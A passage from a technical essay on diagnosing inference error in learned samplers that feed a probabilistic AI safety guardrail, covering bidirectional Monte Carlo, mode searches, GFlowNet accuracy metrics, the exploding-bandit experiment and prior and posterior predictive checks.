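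Nicoli and colleagues applied this estimator to a lattice field theory, a physical model with a number at every point of a grid. Reversing the sign of every number leaves the probability unchanged, so at some settings the distribution has two equal modes. On a 16 × 8 grid, a flow trained on its own draws found only one of them, and the estimated coverage was about 0.5. They also prove that when the sampler's draws and the reference draws cover different regions, the estimate of Z from the sampler's draws is typically too low and the estimate from the reference draws is typically too high. A gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning sign of this mismatch.

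Needing exact draws for the observed log limits the usefulness of this check, because anyone who has them can estimate the harm directly. Both groups of physicists obtained their reference draws from long Markov chain runs, and they knew from the symmetry of their models how many modes to expect. The designers of a guardrail have no such symmetry from which to infer that crossed wires are missing. They could still compute careful reference draws for a few logs to check an amortized sampler that will handle many more.

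### One exact draw from each simulated log

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) relies on the fact that the true hypothesis for a simulated log is a single exact draw from the posterior given that log. The simplest way to use this fact is to take the natural logarithm of the probability the sampler assigns to the true hypothesis and average it over many simulated logs, as Delaunoy did to compare neural methods. If the true hypothesis is C, the result for that log is −9.2 when the sampler assigns C a probability of 0.0001, and minus infinity when it assigns C zero.

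A low value on one log does not prove that the sampler is wrong, because an exact sampler also gives C a low probability when the log is misleading. If the designers can compute scores, they can check this by comparing the weight of the truth with the weights of the sampler's draws. For an exact sampler, all these weights are equal. On the valve log, C has a weight of 50 and the other hypotheses have weights of 0.0108. According to the scores, C is 0.56 times as probable as A, but the sampler makes it only 0.00012 times as probable. If the scores are right, a single case like this proves inference error, and the check doesn't require knowing Z.

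The weight is also a very good test quantity for SBC. It equals the density ratio multiplied by Z, and Z is the same for every hypothesis on a given log, so the weight and the ratio produce the same ranks. If the network outputs its own probabilities, the designers can therefore run the ideal test that Modrák and colleagues regarded as impractical. They don't have to think of C in advance, but they still need enough simulations for the simulator to draw it.

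### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

An exact draw can also help to bound Z from above. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that a lower bound only requires finding hypotheses with high scores, while an upper bound requires ruling out additional mass anywhere else. They get an upper bound by running a standard method backwards from the exact draw.

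The standard method is annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from the prior to the posterior:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and set a running weight to 1.
2. Raise a power β from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step, multiply the running weight by the current hypothesis's likelihood to the power of the increase in β. Then move the hypothesis with a Markov chain step suited to the distribution prior × likelihood^β.
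3. Repeat the whole run several times and average the final weights.

The average is an unbiased estimate of Z, but most runs may give values much too low, balanced by a few very high ones. The estimate exceeds Z by a factor of a with probability less than 1/a, so its logarithm works as a lower bound on log Z. For a simulated log, Grosse and colleagues also start from the true hypothesis and lower β from 1 to 0, dividing by the likelihood terms instead of multiplying. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z and hence an upper bound on log Z. Both bounds approach log Z as the number of steps grows.

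The upper bound requires an exact draw. With a single step, the backward method averages 1/likelihood over posterior draws and takes the reciprocal. For the valve, exact draws give 0.0158 in the long run. Draws from the sampler that never returns C give 0.0109, which is below the true value and so not an upper bound. The method therefore works only on simulated data. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound for real data.

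They treat a gap of one unit in log Z as accurate enough for comparing models. A guardrail needs more precision, because missing C lowers the log of the average weight by only 0.38, while a difference of one unit corresponds to losing 63% of the posterior. If the designers run enough steps to make the bounds much tighter than this, they can compare them with the sampler's average weight on the same simulated log. An average weight clearly below the lower bound means the sampler is missing modes.

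Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, extended the method to measure the accuracy of the annealing sampler itself. On average, the gap between the bounds is at least the relative entropy between the sampler's final draws and the exact posterior, summed over both directions. They tested this on 7 × 7 grids small enough to solve exactly. One grid had four regions separated by barriers, and one region held 87% of the mass. With 1,000 intermediate distributions, the true error was 1.085 and the bound was 1.184. On an easy grid without barriers, the bound was more than ten times the true error, but both were small. The result applies to annealing and similar staged methods, and does not directly measure the error of a trained network.

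To apply the test to real data, Grosse and colleagues estimate the model's general settings, such as the noise level, from the real dataset and use them to simulate a similar dataset. They then check whether the lower bound improves at about the same rate on both as the number of steps grows. They describe this comparison as heuristic and would prefer a stronger one. Like posterior SBC, the procedure will not simulate crossed wires if the fit to the real log has ruled them out.

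### Independent references for the observed log

For the observed log, the designers can still estimate Z with a second method and compare the result with the sampler's average weight. An unbiased estimate of Z is rarely far too high, so a second estimate well above the average weight is good evidence that the sampler is missing mass. An equal or lower estimate may only mean that the second method missed the same modes. Xu found that a simple annealing reference was off by 4.1 units in log Z and never detected missing mass. A well-tuned version did better, but it also detected nothing when run with too little compute.

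Parallel tempering avoids estimating Z. It runs copies of a Markov chain on increasingly flattened versions of the posterior, where moving between modes is easier, and swaps states between neighbouring copies. The fraction of time the chain on the original posterior spends in each mode estimates that mode's probability. Comparing these estimates with the sampler's output can reveal modes the sampler missed or visited in the wrong proportions. With 16 copies and 3,000 steps, Xu's reference matched the true missing mass to four decimal places.

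Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may appear. Feng and colleagues point out that tempering helps chains move between modes that some chain has found, but that the results still cannot include a mode that no chain has visited. Ordinary chains will also agree if they all start in the same mode. Grosse and colleagues reported in 2015 that even very different estimators of Z can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

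### Searching from many starting points

Xu's own check looks for missed modes directly. The argument for it is that finding one point in a missed mode is easier than training a sampler to draw from that mode correctly. The check needs scores and their derivatives, and it needs draws from the sampler but not their probabilities:

1. Start from many random points spread over a wide region and climb towards higher scores. Then use second derivatives to locate each peak precisely and discard duplicates.
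2. Estimate the mass around each peak by fitting a normal distribution to it. In d dimensions, the log of the mass is log(score at the peak) + (d/2) × log(2π) − (1/2) × log(det A), where A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log(score) at the peak. Divide each mass by the total to get p.
3. Assign each of the sampler's draws to the nearest peak, measuring distance relative to the width of the peak. The share of draws at each peak is q.
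4. Add up p − q over the peaks where p is larger.

The normal approximation can be rough, but if its estimate of every mode's mass is off by the same factor, the error cancels when the masses are divided by their total.

Xu tried the check on three 16-dimensional problems with known answers: the mixture of eight normal distributions, Many-Well (which has 32 non-normal modes), and a rotated and stretched version of Many-Well. The table gives computation as a percentage of that used to train the sampler, and errors are in the estimated missing mass.

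| Problem | Search cost | Search error | Annealed reference cost | Annealed reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight normals | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.008 |
| Rotated Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

These searches used 256 starting points. With 1,024, the error on the first problem fell to 0.0001, and the search used 10.4% as much computation as training. In a separate comparison on Many-Well, parallel tempering needed almost 16 times as much computation as the search to reach similar accuracy. The search needs more computation in higher dimensions because the matrix of second derivatives grows quickly. At 128 dimensions, it took 18.7% of the training time, and Xu estimates that it would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

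The estimate can be badly wrong if the search is incomplete. For example, if the posterior has two equal modes and both the sampler and the search find only the first, the estimated missing mass is zero instead of one half. To check for this, Xu repeats the calculation with a quarter of the starting points. A result passes only if the full search finds less than 10% more modes and less than 10% more mass than the smaller one, and modes found from just one starting point hold less than 5% of the mass. Of 60 combinations of problem, search size and random seed, 16 passed, and 15 of those had errors of at most about 0.01. Xu chose the thresholds by judgement and did not calibrate them on other problems, so the check could be less reliable on a new problem.

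Such a test cannot detect a mode that is hard to reach from any starting point. If each start reaches the mode with probability a, then all R starts miss it with probability (1 − a)^R. When a is 0.0001, even 1,024 starts miss it about 90% of the time. The smaller search will almost certainly miss it too, so the two results agree. In one of Xu's runs, both searches found the same four of eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

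A mode can be important and still hard to find. Xu ran five searches for the stable arrangements of a 13-atom cluster, which number about 1,500. Each search used 6,000 starts and found between 413 and 446 arrangements, including the one with the lowest energy. At low temperatures, that arrangement holds nearly all the probability, so missing the others has little effect. At high temperatures, much of the probability lies in broad, shallow regions, and 500 starts captured only 3% to 4% of the probability mass found by 6,000. Xu found no temperature at which several modes mattered and the search was reliable.

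Better starting points can help recover missing modes. Feng and colleagues generate training points by adding random noise to draws, moving each one downhill to the nearest low-energy region, and then moving it randomly for a short time. On two test problems, networks trained with these points recovered every mode, while several other training methods missed some. The extra points help only if the noise moves some of them close enough to each missing mode.

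### Why a finite search cannot certify completeness

Xu proves that this limitation applies to any method that only evaluates scores and their derivatives at a finite number of points and with finite precision. For any target, one can add a narrow peak so far from the evaluated points that the scores and derivatives there change by less than the precision of the calculation. The peak can hold nearly all the mass of the new target. The method therefore returns the same answer for both targets, even if the sampler fully covers the original and misses almost all the mass of the new one.

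The argument is even simpler for discrete hypotheses, because knowing the score of one hypothesis may not help predict the score of another. With ten variables, scoring every possible causal diagram would take more than 130 years at a billion diagrams per second, and until then an unscored diagram could have most of the posterior mass.

The theorem allows the target to be any function, but the designers of a guardrail also know that the prior probabilities add up to one and that the likelihood of a discrete log cannot exceed one. Suppose they have scored only A and B. The remaining prior probability is 0.01, so the remaining scores add up to at most 0.01. Z is therefore at most 0.0208, and the unscored hypotheses have at most 48% of the posterior. This guarantee is too loose to clear the valve action, and it becomes useless for long logs. If a log has 100 readings and the best hypothesis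 gives each of them a probability of 0.1, its likelihood is 10^−100. The unscored hypotheses would need a total prior below roughly that size for the guarantee to be useful. Otherwise, the designers would have to find much tighter limits on how well whole groups of unscored hypotheses could explain the log.

### Hypotheses without gradients

Xu's check does not work for discrete hypotheses, because they have no slope to climb and no second derivatives from which to estimate a mode's mass, but parts of it have discrete counterparts. For causal diagrams, a search could start from many random diagrams and add, remove or reverse one arrow at a time as long as the score improves. The sum of the scores of the distinct diagrams it finds is a guaranteed lower bound on Z, so no normal approximation is needed. If this sum is well above the sampler's average weight, the sampler is missing mass. If the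 sampler hardly ever draws one of the high-scoring diagrams, the designers have found a specific fault.

The other methods need little change. Annealing and parallel tempering require only scores and a way to move between hypotheses, and the grids that Grosse and colleagues solved exactly were discrete. The designers can also count the results that the search has found only once. A high count suggests that more starts would find new results, but a low count does not rule out diagrams that the search can hardly reach.

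Hypotheses in natural language are harder to check. "The sensor has crossed wires" and "two leads on the sensor are swapped" may describe the same fault, so a sentence can be missing from the draws even though the sampler found the hypothesis. The designers would have to group sentences by meaning before comparing p with q, and mistakes in the grouping could create or hide a missed mode. They would also need a prior and likelihood that score each sentence. Without these scores, a person or another language model can still propose hypotheses that the sampler never returned, but nobody can calculate how much posterior mass those hypotheses should have.

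## Tests on problems whose posterior is known

Designers can measure a sampler's inference error directly on problems whose exact posterior they can obtain. When the posterior is unknown, no search can prove that the sampler has found every mode. Problems with known posteriors are usually smaller or simpler than the ones a guardrail would face, so a sampler that does well on them may not do well on those.

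### Where exact posteriors come from

Some models have a formula for the posterior, as in the earlier example of a quantity with a normal prior and one noisy measurement. Similar formulas exist for models with thousands of variables, which allows tests on large problems. But these posteriors tend to be simple, and many have only one mode.

If the set of hypotheses is finite and small enough to enumerate, designers can score every hypothesis and divide each score by the total to get the posterior, as in the valve example. This works for posteriors of any shape.

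For other problems, designers can run a trusted method for a long time and treat its draws as a reference. The 2021 simulation-based inference benchmark by Lueckmann and colleagues supplies reference draws for ten observations in each task. A reference from a long run can be wrong. If the run missed a mode, a sampler that found it would look worse than one that also missed it.

### Three ways to measure the error

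Let p(h) be the exact posterior probability of a hypothesis and q(h) the probability that the sampler gives it. The simplest distance between them is the total variation:

total variation = ½ × sum over h of |p(h) − q(h)|

For the valve sampler that never draws C, the three differences are 0.263, 0.053 and 0.316. Half their sum is 0.316, which is the posterior mass of C.

Harm probabilities lie between zero and one, so with enough draws the average rule's estimate of harm is off by at most the sampler's total variation. For this sampler the error is 0.296 − 0.017, or 0.279. If a sampler's total variation is 0.02 and the guardrail's limit is 0.10, the guardrail can wrongly admit only actions whose exact estimate lies between 0.10 and 0.12.

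The cautious rule lacks this protection, because a hypothesis can be too improbable to affect the total variation much and still have the highest harm probability on the list.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy:

KL(p, q) = sum over h of p(h) × log(p(h) / q(h))

The KL divergence between the exact posterior p and the sampler's distribution q depends on their order. KL(p, q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to any hypothesis that has positive probability under p. KL(q, p) averages over the sampler's draws, so a missed mode increases it only modestly.

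When designers have only draws, they can train a classifier to tell the sampler's draws from the reference draws. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × the total variation distance between the two distributions.

| Valve sampler | Total variation | KL(p, q) | KL(q, p) | Best classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never draws C | 0.316 | Infinite | 0.38 | 65.8% |
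| Draws C 1% of the time | 0.306 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 65.3% |
| Returns the prior | 0.330 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 66.5% |

All three samplers would make the guardrail open the valve. Each can pass at least one of the earlier checks, but comparing their samples with the exact posterior reveals the errors in all three.

### Transformers and other networks on the benchmark

*OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares four neural methods on ten of the benchmark's tasks. Neural posterior estimation learns only the posterior. Simformer and ACE, both transformers, can also estimate other distributions under the same model, such as the distribution of the data for a given parameter value. The paper's own network, OneFlowSBI, can do this too, without the heavy computation that transformers need on large problems. Each method was trained on 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 simulations, and a classifier compared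 its draws with the reference draws.

With 30,000 simulations, OneFlowSBI was at least as accurate as neural posterior estimation on nine of the ten tasks and about as accurate as the two transformers overall. The best method varied by task. OneFlowSBI trailed on several tasks with 10,000 simulations but caught up or moved ahead with more.

The comparison also shows that a calibration check can miss inaccurate draws. Nautival and colleagues checked OneFlowSBI's credible regions on 1,000 new simulated datasets per task. On SLCP, a task with a simple likelihood and a complicated posterior, coverage was close to correct, but the draws were clearly less accurate than the best method's, as measured by the classifier. On a regression task with yes-or-no data, OneFlowSBI was at least as accurate as the other methods but still overconfident, because its regions were slightly too small.

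Ten observations per task are too few to find errors that occur only on unusual data. The log in the valve example makes up about 1.6% of the model's simulated logs, so a set of ten would have only about a 15% chance of including it. To test a guardrail's sampler, designers would do better to choose logs for which a harmful hypothesis is plausible and compute reference posteriors for those.

### Grids and small causal diagrams

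GFlowNet researchers often use a grid as a test problem. The network starts in one corner and at each step either increases a coordinate by one or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives every cell a score of at least 0.01, with an extra 0.5 in each corner region and another 2 in a small block inside each region. On a two-dimensional grid, this creates four modes, each with about 24% of the total score. A network that found only one mode would have a total variation distance of about 0.76 from the target distribution.

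The largest grid had 128 cells along each of three dimensions, or about 2.1 million cells. The network can reach a cell by an enormous number of paths, but a program can compute the exact q for every cell without listing them. It works outwards from the start, adding up the probability of arriving at each cell from its predecessors, then multiplying by the probability of stopping there. Dividing each cell's score by the total gives the exact target.

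Causal diagrams are closer to what a guardrail might use. Deleu and colleagues applied GFlowNets to them in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). Tests since then have often used five variables, because only 29,281 diagrams without loops are possible at that size. Niu and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a diagram with five arrows, trained several GFlowNets, and computed the total variation exactly. Even at this size the calculation was slow. Most of the methods took about five times as long on five variables as on ten, where exact comparison is impossible.

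The target in this experiment was a set of scores, not a Bayesian posterior. Each diagram's score was the tenth power of its improvement in fit over a diagram with no arrows, scaled so that the true diagram scored 1. The test therefore measured whether the network could match given scores, which is the sampler's task. A posterior from the same data could be more sharply peaked and harder to learn.

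Finding more of the modes does not ensure that a sampler gives them the right probabilities. Niu and colleagues added a local search that steers training towards high-scoring objects. On four collections of biological and molecular sequences, the search found more of these objects, but on three it made the overall distribution less accurate. It also increased the total variation on the five-variable diagrams.

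### Networks that cannot represent the target

More training will not always fix an inaccurate GFlowNet. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies GFlowNets that build graphs using a standard graph neural network, which describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Such a network sometimes cannot distinguish one pair of nodes from another, even though joining the first pair would produce a different graph from joining the second, so it must give both choices the same probability.

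Four small examples use graphs with eight nodes and three edges per node. In each, adding one more edge could produce either of two graphs, with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network gave each graph a probability of one half, so its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. A modified network that also processed the graph each choice would produce learned the correct probabilities.

da Silva and colleagues also prove that the damage from a training error depends on where it occurs. If a network sends too much probability into one branch at an early stage, the error can affect every object in that branch, so a mismatch near the start can matter more than one of the same size near the end. An average training loss that treats every step equally does not reflect this.

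*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected losses of three standard training methods to the error in the final distribution. Such results can make a training loss easier to interpret, but a loss computed only on the paths that training visits doesn't measure error on the others. For example, the GFlowNet that never built C had zero loss on every path to A or B.

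### The flow-consistency metric

For problems too large for exact total variation, da Silva and colleagues propose a metric called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It compares the sampler with the target on small groups of objects:

1. Choose a group of objects at random.
2. Divide each object's score by the total score of the group.
3. Divide the probability that the sampler gives each object by its total for the group.
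4. Compute the total variation between the two sets of results, and average it over many groups.

The normalising constant cancels in the second step, so its value isn't needed. For the valve sampler that never draws C, the group of A and B gives zero because their ratio is correct. The group of A and C gives 0.357, and that of B and C gives 0.735. If each pair is equally likely, the average is 0.364.

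FCS is zero only if the sampler is exact, provided that every group of the chosen size could be selected. On two tasks where da Silva and colleagues could also compute the total variation, its rank correlations with FCS were 0.99 and 0.90, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

Whether the metric finds missed modes depends on how designers choose the groups. If the groups came from the sampler that drops C, every group would contain only A and B, and the metric would be zero. The paper's implementation instead draws the groups from a fixed policy, which helps if that policy is reasonably likely to build the missing objects.

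This becomes a serious problem with ten variables, which allow more than four quintillion diagrams. Niu and colleagues used 32 groups of 128, so they examined at most 4,096. If designers choose diagrams uniformly at random, most will fit the data badly, and the test will mainly compare diagrams with very little posterior probability. If they choose diagrams that the sampler visits often, they are unlikely to include a mode that the sampler missed.

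Niu and colleagues describe FCS as an unbiased estimate of the total variation, but in the valve example the two values are 0.364 and 0.316. For one way of choosing the groups, da Silva and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between FCS and the total variation. The limit is proportional to the number of possible objects divided by the group size. With ten variables and groups of 128, it is about 10^16 times the largest error in any group's probability, so it is useful only if the sampler is already almost perfect.

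### An accuracy score that a bad sampler can max out

Researchers have also used a simpler measure, which compares the average score of the sampler's draws with the average under the correct distribution. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search GFlowNets*, report it as the accuracy of a GFlowNet:

accuracy = 100% × the smaller of 1 and (mean score of the sampler's draws / mean score under the target)

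A low value shows that the sampler is wrong, unless random variation explains it. But a value of 100% can be misleading, as in the valve example, because a sampler that returns only the highest-scoring object has a mean score above the target's, which the cap reduces to 100%.

| Valve sampler | Accuracy | Total variation | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0 | 0.296 |
| Always returns A | 100% | 0.430 | 0.010 |
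| Never draws C | 100% | 0.316 | 0.017 |
| A 55%, B 14%, C 31% | 97.7% | 0.026 | 0.292 |

The last sampler is nearly right and would block the action, yet it has the lowest accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for a guardrail because a sampler can raise its average score by dropping a harmful hypothesis that is plausible but scores lower than the best explanation.

da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They tested two GFlowNet variants without the usual requirement that the flow into a finished object equal its score. Such a network can reach zero training loss while sampling each object in proportion to its score times an arbitrary factor. Both variants had an accuracy of 100% when generating sets and bags (sets that allow repeats). A standard GFlowNet, which learned the target well according to FCS, had 93.7% on sets and 81.4% on bags. The faulty variants also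 found more high-scoring objects during training, so counting those would have favoured them too.

The choice of measure may also explain why results on local search seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that local search raised the accuracy of one training method from 93.5% to 100% on a collection of small molecules, and from 99.0% to 100% on molecules that might bind to a particular protein. When Niu and colleagues added local search to the same kind of training on sequence tasks from the same two sources, the total variation got worse. The experiments differed in other ways, but a search that raises the average score can easily produce both results.

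### The exploding bandit

Unlike these tests, the gambling experiment in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a guardrail, and it is small enough for exact inference. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms of a machine. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's mean reward is the number of rewarded features it has set to 1, and each reward includes normal noise with variance 1.

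The agent starts by considering all 1,024 possible hidden vectors equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each reward. It prefers arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected value of the best arm's mean reward, about 4.1. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with safety, because the most rewarding arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Episodes last at most 25 steps and end early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

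Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using several limits on the probability of harm. The first "cheats" by using the true hidden vector. The second is the average rule, and the third is the cautious rule with its list of plausible hypotheses. The fourth picks the hypothesis whose posterior probability times harm probability is highest, then uses that hypothesis's harm probability. In the valve example, it would pick C and use 0.90.

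| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hidden vector | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | Usually higher than with the average rule |
| Average rule | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Usually lower than with the true vector |
| Cautious rule, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but early deaths reduce it at a limit of 0.1 |
| Cautious rule, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
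| Single cautious hypothesis | Similar to the cautious rule with a low α | Similar to the cautious rule with a low α |

With intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed much like the average rule, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Because the true vector has a prior probability of only 1 in 1,024, the cautious rule's theoretical guarantee limits the chance of failure to 10% only if α is below about 0.0001.

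In a separate test without rejections or explosions, when α was large, the rule's estimate matched or exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theory guarantees. This high rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

The deaths in this experiment are due to limited data and chance. There is no inference error, because the guardrails use the exact posterior, and no model error, because the hidden vector comes from the agent's own prior and the rewards follow the assumed distribution.

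Even when the guardrail uses the true vector, the machine can still explode by chance. An arm with a mean reward of 3 has about a 13% chance of exploding, so a limit of 0.10 blocks it. An arm with a mean of 2 has about a 1.7% chance, so it passes. If the agent chose such an arm at all 25 steps, the machine would still explode in about 35% of episodes.

### Putting a learned sampler into the bandit

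The same experiment could measure how many deaths a learned sampler causes. The designers would train a network to infer the hidden vector from past actions and rewards, then give its draws to the guardrail in place of the exact posterior. The agent would keep its exact beliefs, so that only the guardrail changed. At each step, the designers would:

1. Compute the harm estimate for the chosen arm from the network's draws and from the exact posterior.
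2. Follow the decision based on the network's draws, and record the other one.
3. If the machine explodes, check whether the exact guardrail would have blocked that arm.

A death on an arm that the exact guardrail would have blocked is a miss caused by inference error. It is better to compare decisions within the same episode than total deaths between separate runs, because one different decision changes all the data that follow.

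If the network outputs its probabilities, the designers can use them to compute the average harm over all 1,024 vectors instead of estimating it from draws. If this average would have blocked the arm, the network learned well enough and the guardrail took too few draws. If it would have admitted the arm, the error is in the network's distribution. The designers can then check which vectors the network underweights and whether the importance weights or simulation-based calibration would have given any warning.

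They could also introduce model error by giving the guardrail a wrong prior while still drawing the hidden vector uniformly. Since they would know the size of both the inference error and the model error, they could test whether a diagnostic correctly identifies which is responsible.

### From small problems to large ones

A network can succeed on a small problem because its training covered the possibilities thoroughly. Niu and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds of 128 objects each, or 256,000 objects, which is almost nine for every possible diagram on five variables. On ten variables, the same amount of training could cover at most about six in every hundred trillion diagrams, so the network would have to get the probabilities of nearly all diagrams right without having trained on them.

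*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) supports this concern with theoretical bounds showing how a larger space of objects hurts generalisation. It proposes training separate GFlowNets on parts of the space and another GFlowNet to divide the probability among them. In its experiments, this method covered more modes and matched the target better than training a single network.

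The ranking of methods can also change with grid size. On a 20 × 20 grid with 16 objects per training round, Niu and colleagues found that Q-Much, a method based on reinforcement learning, beat a standard GFlowNet method. On a 128 × 128 grid with the same number of objects per round, neither method learned the target well, and Q-Much did worse. The modes on a small grid are close together, so even random moves have a good chance of reaching them.

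A small test can also leave out the feature that causes inference to fail. In the experiment by da Silva and colleagues, the standard network could not tell apart certain graphs with eight nodes, so a test on five-node graphs would not have included them. Failing a small test is more informative than passing one, because failure often points to a coding mistake or a limit of the network that adding variables would not remove.

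Designers can make small tests harder in ways that resemble the large problem. They could train the network on only 1% of the five-variable diagrams and measure its error on the rest, or choose data for which the two best explanations differ by many arrows. Such a test would show whether the network can find and weight hypotheses far from anything in its training, but not whether it can do this among quintillions of diagrams.

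They can also build a large problem from small ones. Suppose a plant has 40 separate valves, each with its own log and the three hypotheses from the example. There are about 12 quintillion combinations, but the exact posterior probability of each is the product of 40 known probabilities. If a sampler drops hypotheses with 1% of the posterior mass for every valve, it covers only 67% of the combined posterior, so its total variation distance from the exact posterior is 0.33.

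But if the harm from opening a valve depends only on that valve's state, the harm estimate is off by at most 0.01. A large total variation over whole hypotheses can therefore overstate the error in the harm estimate, so designers should also compare the harm probabilities. The test is easier than inference in a real plant because its valves are independent, while in a plant one fault can change the evidence for another. A network that handles each valve separately could pass this test and still miss a harm that occurs only when two faults combine.

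## Checks on the prior and likelihood, and how model error causes sampler error

To find errors in the prior or the likelihood, a model's designers have to compare the model with real data. This comparison also matters for inference error if the sampler is a trained network, because the network may be unreliable when the real data differ from its training simulations.

### Prior predictive checks

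In a prior predictive check, the designers draw hypotheses from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and see whether the real dataset resembles the simulated ones. The statistician George Box proposed a general version in 1980. It computes the probability of the real data under the whole model, which is the normalising constant Z, and the share of simulated datasets that are less probable. This share is a p-value, and a very small one means that the real data are among the least probable that the model can generate.

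Suppose the pressure in a pipe, measured from its usual level, has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A gauge with noise of variance 1 gives four readings: 4.5, 5.5, 4.0 and 6.0. Under the model, the average of four readings has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The observed average of 5.0 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The probability of an average at least that far from zero is about 0.000008, so the model fails the check.

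The failure could come from either the prior or the likelihood. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov developed tests of prior-data conflict in 2006 to help distinguish them. These tests separate the information in the data about the unknown quantity from features of the data whose distribution does not depend on it. Here, the average of the readings contains all the information about the pressure, while their spread around the average depends only on the noise. The squared deviations from the average add up to 2.5. Under the model, this sum averages 3 and exceeds 2.5 about 48% of the time, so the assumed noise looks right and the conflict is between the average and the prior.

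Even then, the mistake may be in the likelihood rather than the prior. A gauge that always reads five units too high could have produced the same numbers at normal pressure, and the likelihood would then be wrong because it leaves out the offset.

Prior predictive checks need only a simulator, so no fault in the sampler can affect them. But they may not detect the model errors that matter most to a guardrail. In the valve example, the log has a probability of 0.0158 under the correct model. This falls only to 0.0110 if the designers leave out C or give it a prior of 0.00001, and to 0.0108 if they give it the wrong likelihood. If ordinary logs have probabilities of about 0.01, this log will look ordinary in all three cases.

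More logs help only if the designers check the right feature. Under the model without C, the chance that three independent logs all show this pattern is about 1.7 in a million. But many other sets of three logs may be equally improbable, just as 100 heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence of 100 fair coin flips. The model could therefore pass a test based on total probability, but it would fail a test that counts logs with the suspicious pattern.

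### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check uses hypotheses from the posterior instead. The designers fit the model to the real data, simulate new datasets from the fitted hypotheses, and compare these with the same real data. According to the review *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), the real data should look like a typical simulated dataset.

A posterior predictive check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which makes the test too easy to pass. In the pressure example, the exact posterior has a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 0.2, so the average of four new readings has a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 0.45. The observed average of 5.0 is only 1.5 standard deviations away, with a p-value of 0.14. The model failed the prior predictive check badly but passes this one because fitting moved the estimated pressure towards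 the readings.

The designers can avoid using the data twice by fitting the model to some of the readings and testing it on the rest. If they fit it to 4.5 and 5.5 and test it on 4.0 and 6.0, the p-value falls to 0.07. The model still passes at the usual 5% level because two readings are enough to outweigh much of the bad prior.

Posterior predictive checks also depend on the sampler. Suppose the four readings had averaged 1.5, which is unremarkable under the prior. The exact posterior would have a mean of 1.2, and the check would give a p-value of 0.65. If a coding mistake reversed the sign of the draws, they would centre on −1.2 and the p-value would be about 0.00006, so a designer who trusted the draws would reject a good model.

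Inaccurate draws can also make a bad model pass the check. If the readings averaged 8, the check with exact draws would fail with a p-value of 0.017. A sampler that ignored the prior would centre its draws on 8, and the model would pass easily. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) call such checks an indirect measure of model error for this reason. They add that a network's posterior can look legitimate even when the wrong model has distorted it.

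Some estimates of Z have the same weakness. The guide *Simulation-Based Inference* suggests estimating the probability of the observed data by importance sampling from the network's posterior. For the valve, a sampler that never draws C would give 0.0108 instead of 0.0158. That is almost exactly what a model without C would give, so the designers could mistake inference error for model error.

### Learning the probability of the data

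For most simulators, nobody can compute the probability of a dataset directly. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, estimate it by training a normalizing flow to give high probability density to many datasets simulated from the model. They then compute Box's p-value from the flow's estimates. The method needs neither a likelihood nor a posterior. They developed it for models of infectious disease, where researchers often have to choose between several plausible mechanisms.

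The flow may be inaccurate too, so Chatha and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish its output from the simulator's. If the classifier does better than chance, they advise caution about the estimates. But this tests the flow only on data like its training data, so the flow may still be inaccurate for a real dataset that looks very different. The method also assumes continuous data and may work poorly when each dataset contains many numbers.

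sbi's *How to detect model misspecification*, a page of instructions for a Python toolbox, includes a test of this kind and recommends it for data with few dimensions. Designers can run it before they train a sampler. *Simulation-Based Inference* also describes a simpler check that plots the simulated data and sees whether the real data fall within their range, but this can miss unusual combinations of values that are ordinary on their own.

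A guardrail would have to run such a test on every log. At the 5% level, it would flag about 50 of every 1,000 logs even if the model were perfect. A lower level would reduce false alarms, but the test would miss more real errors.

### Comparing data in summary space

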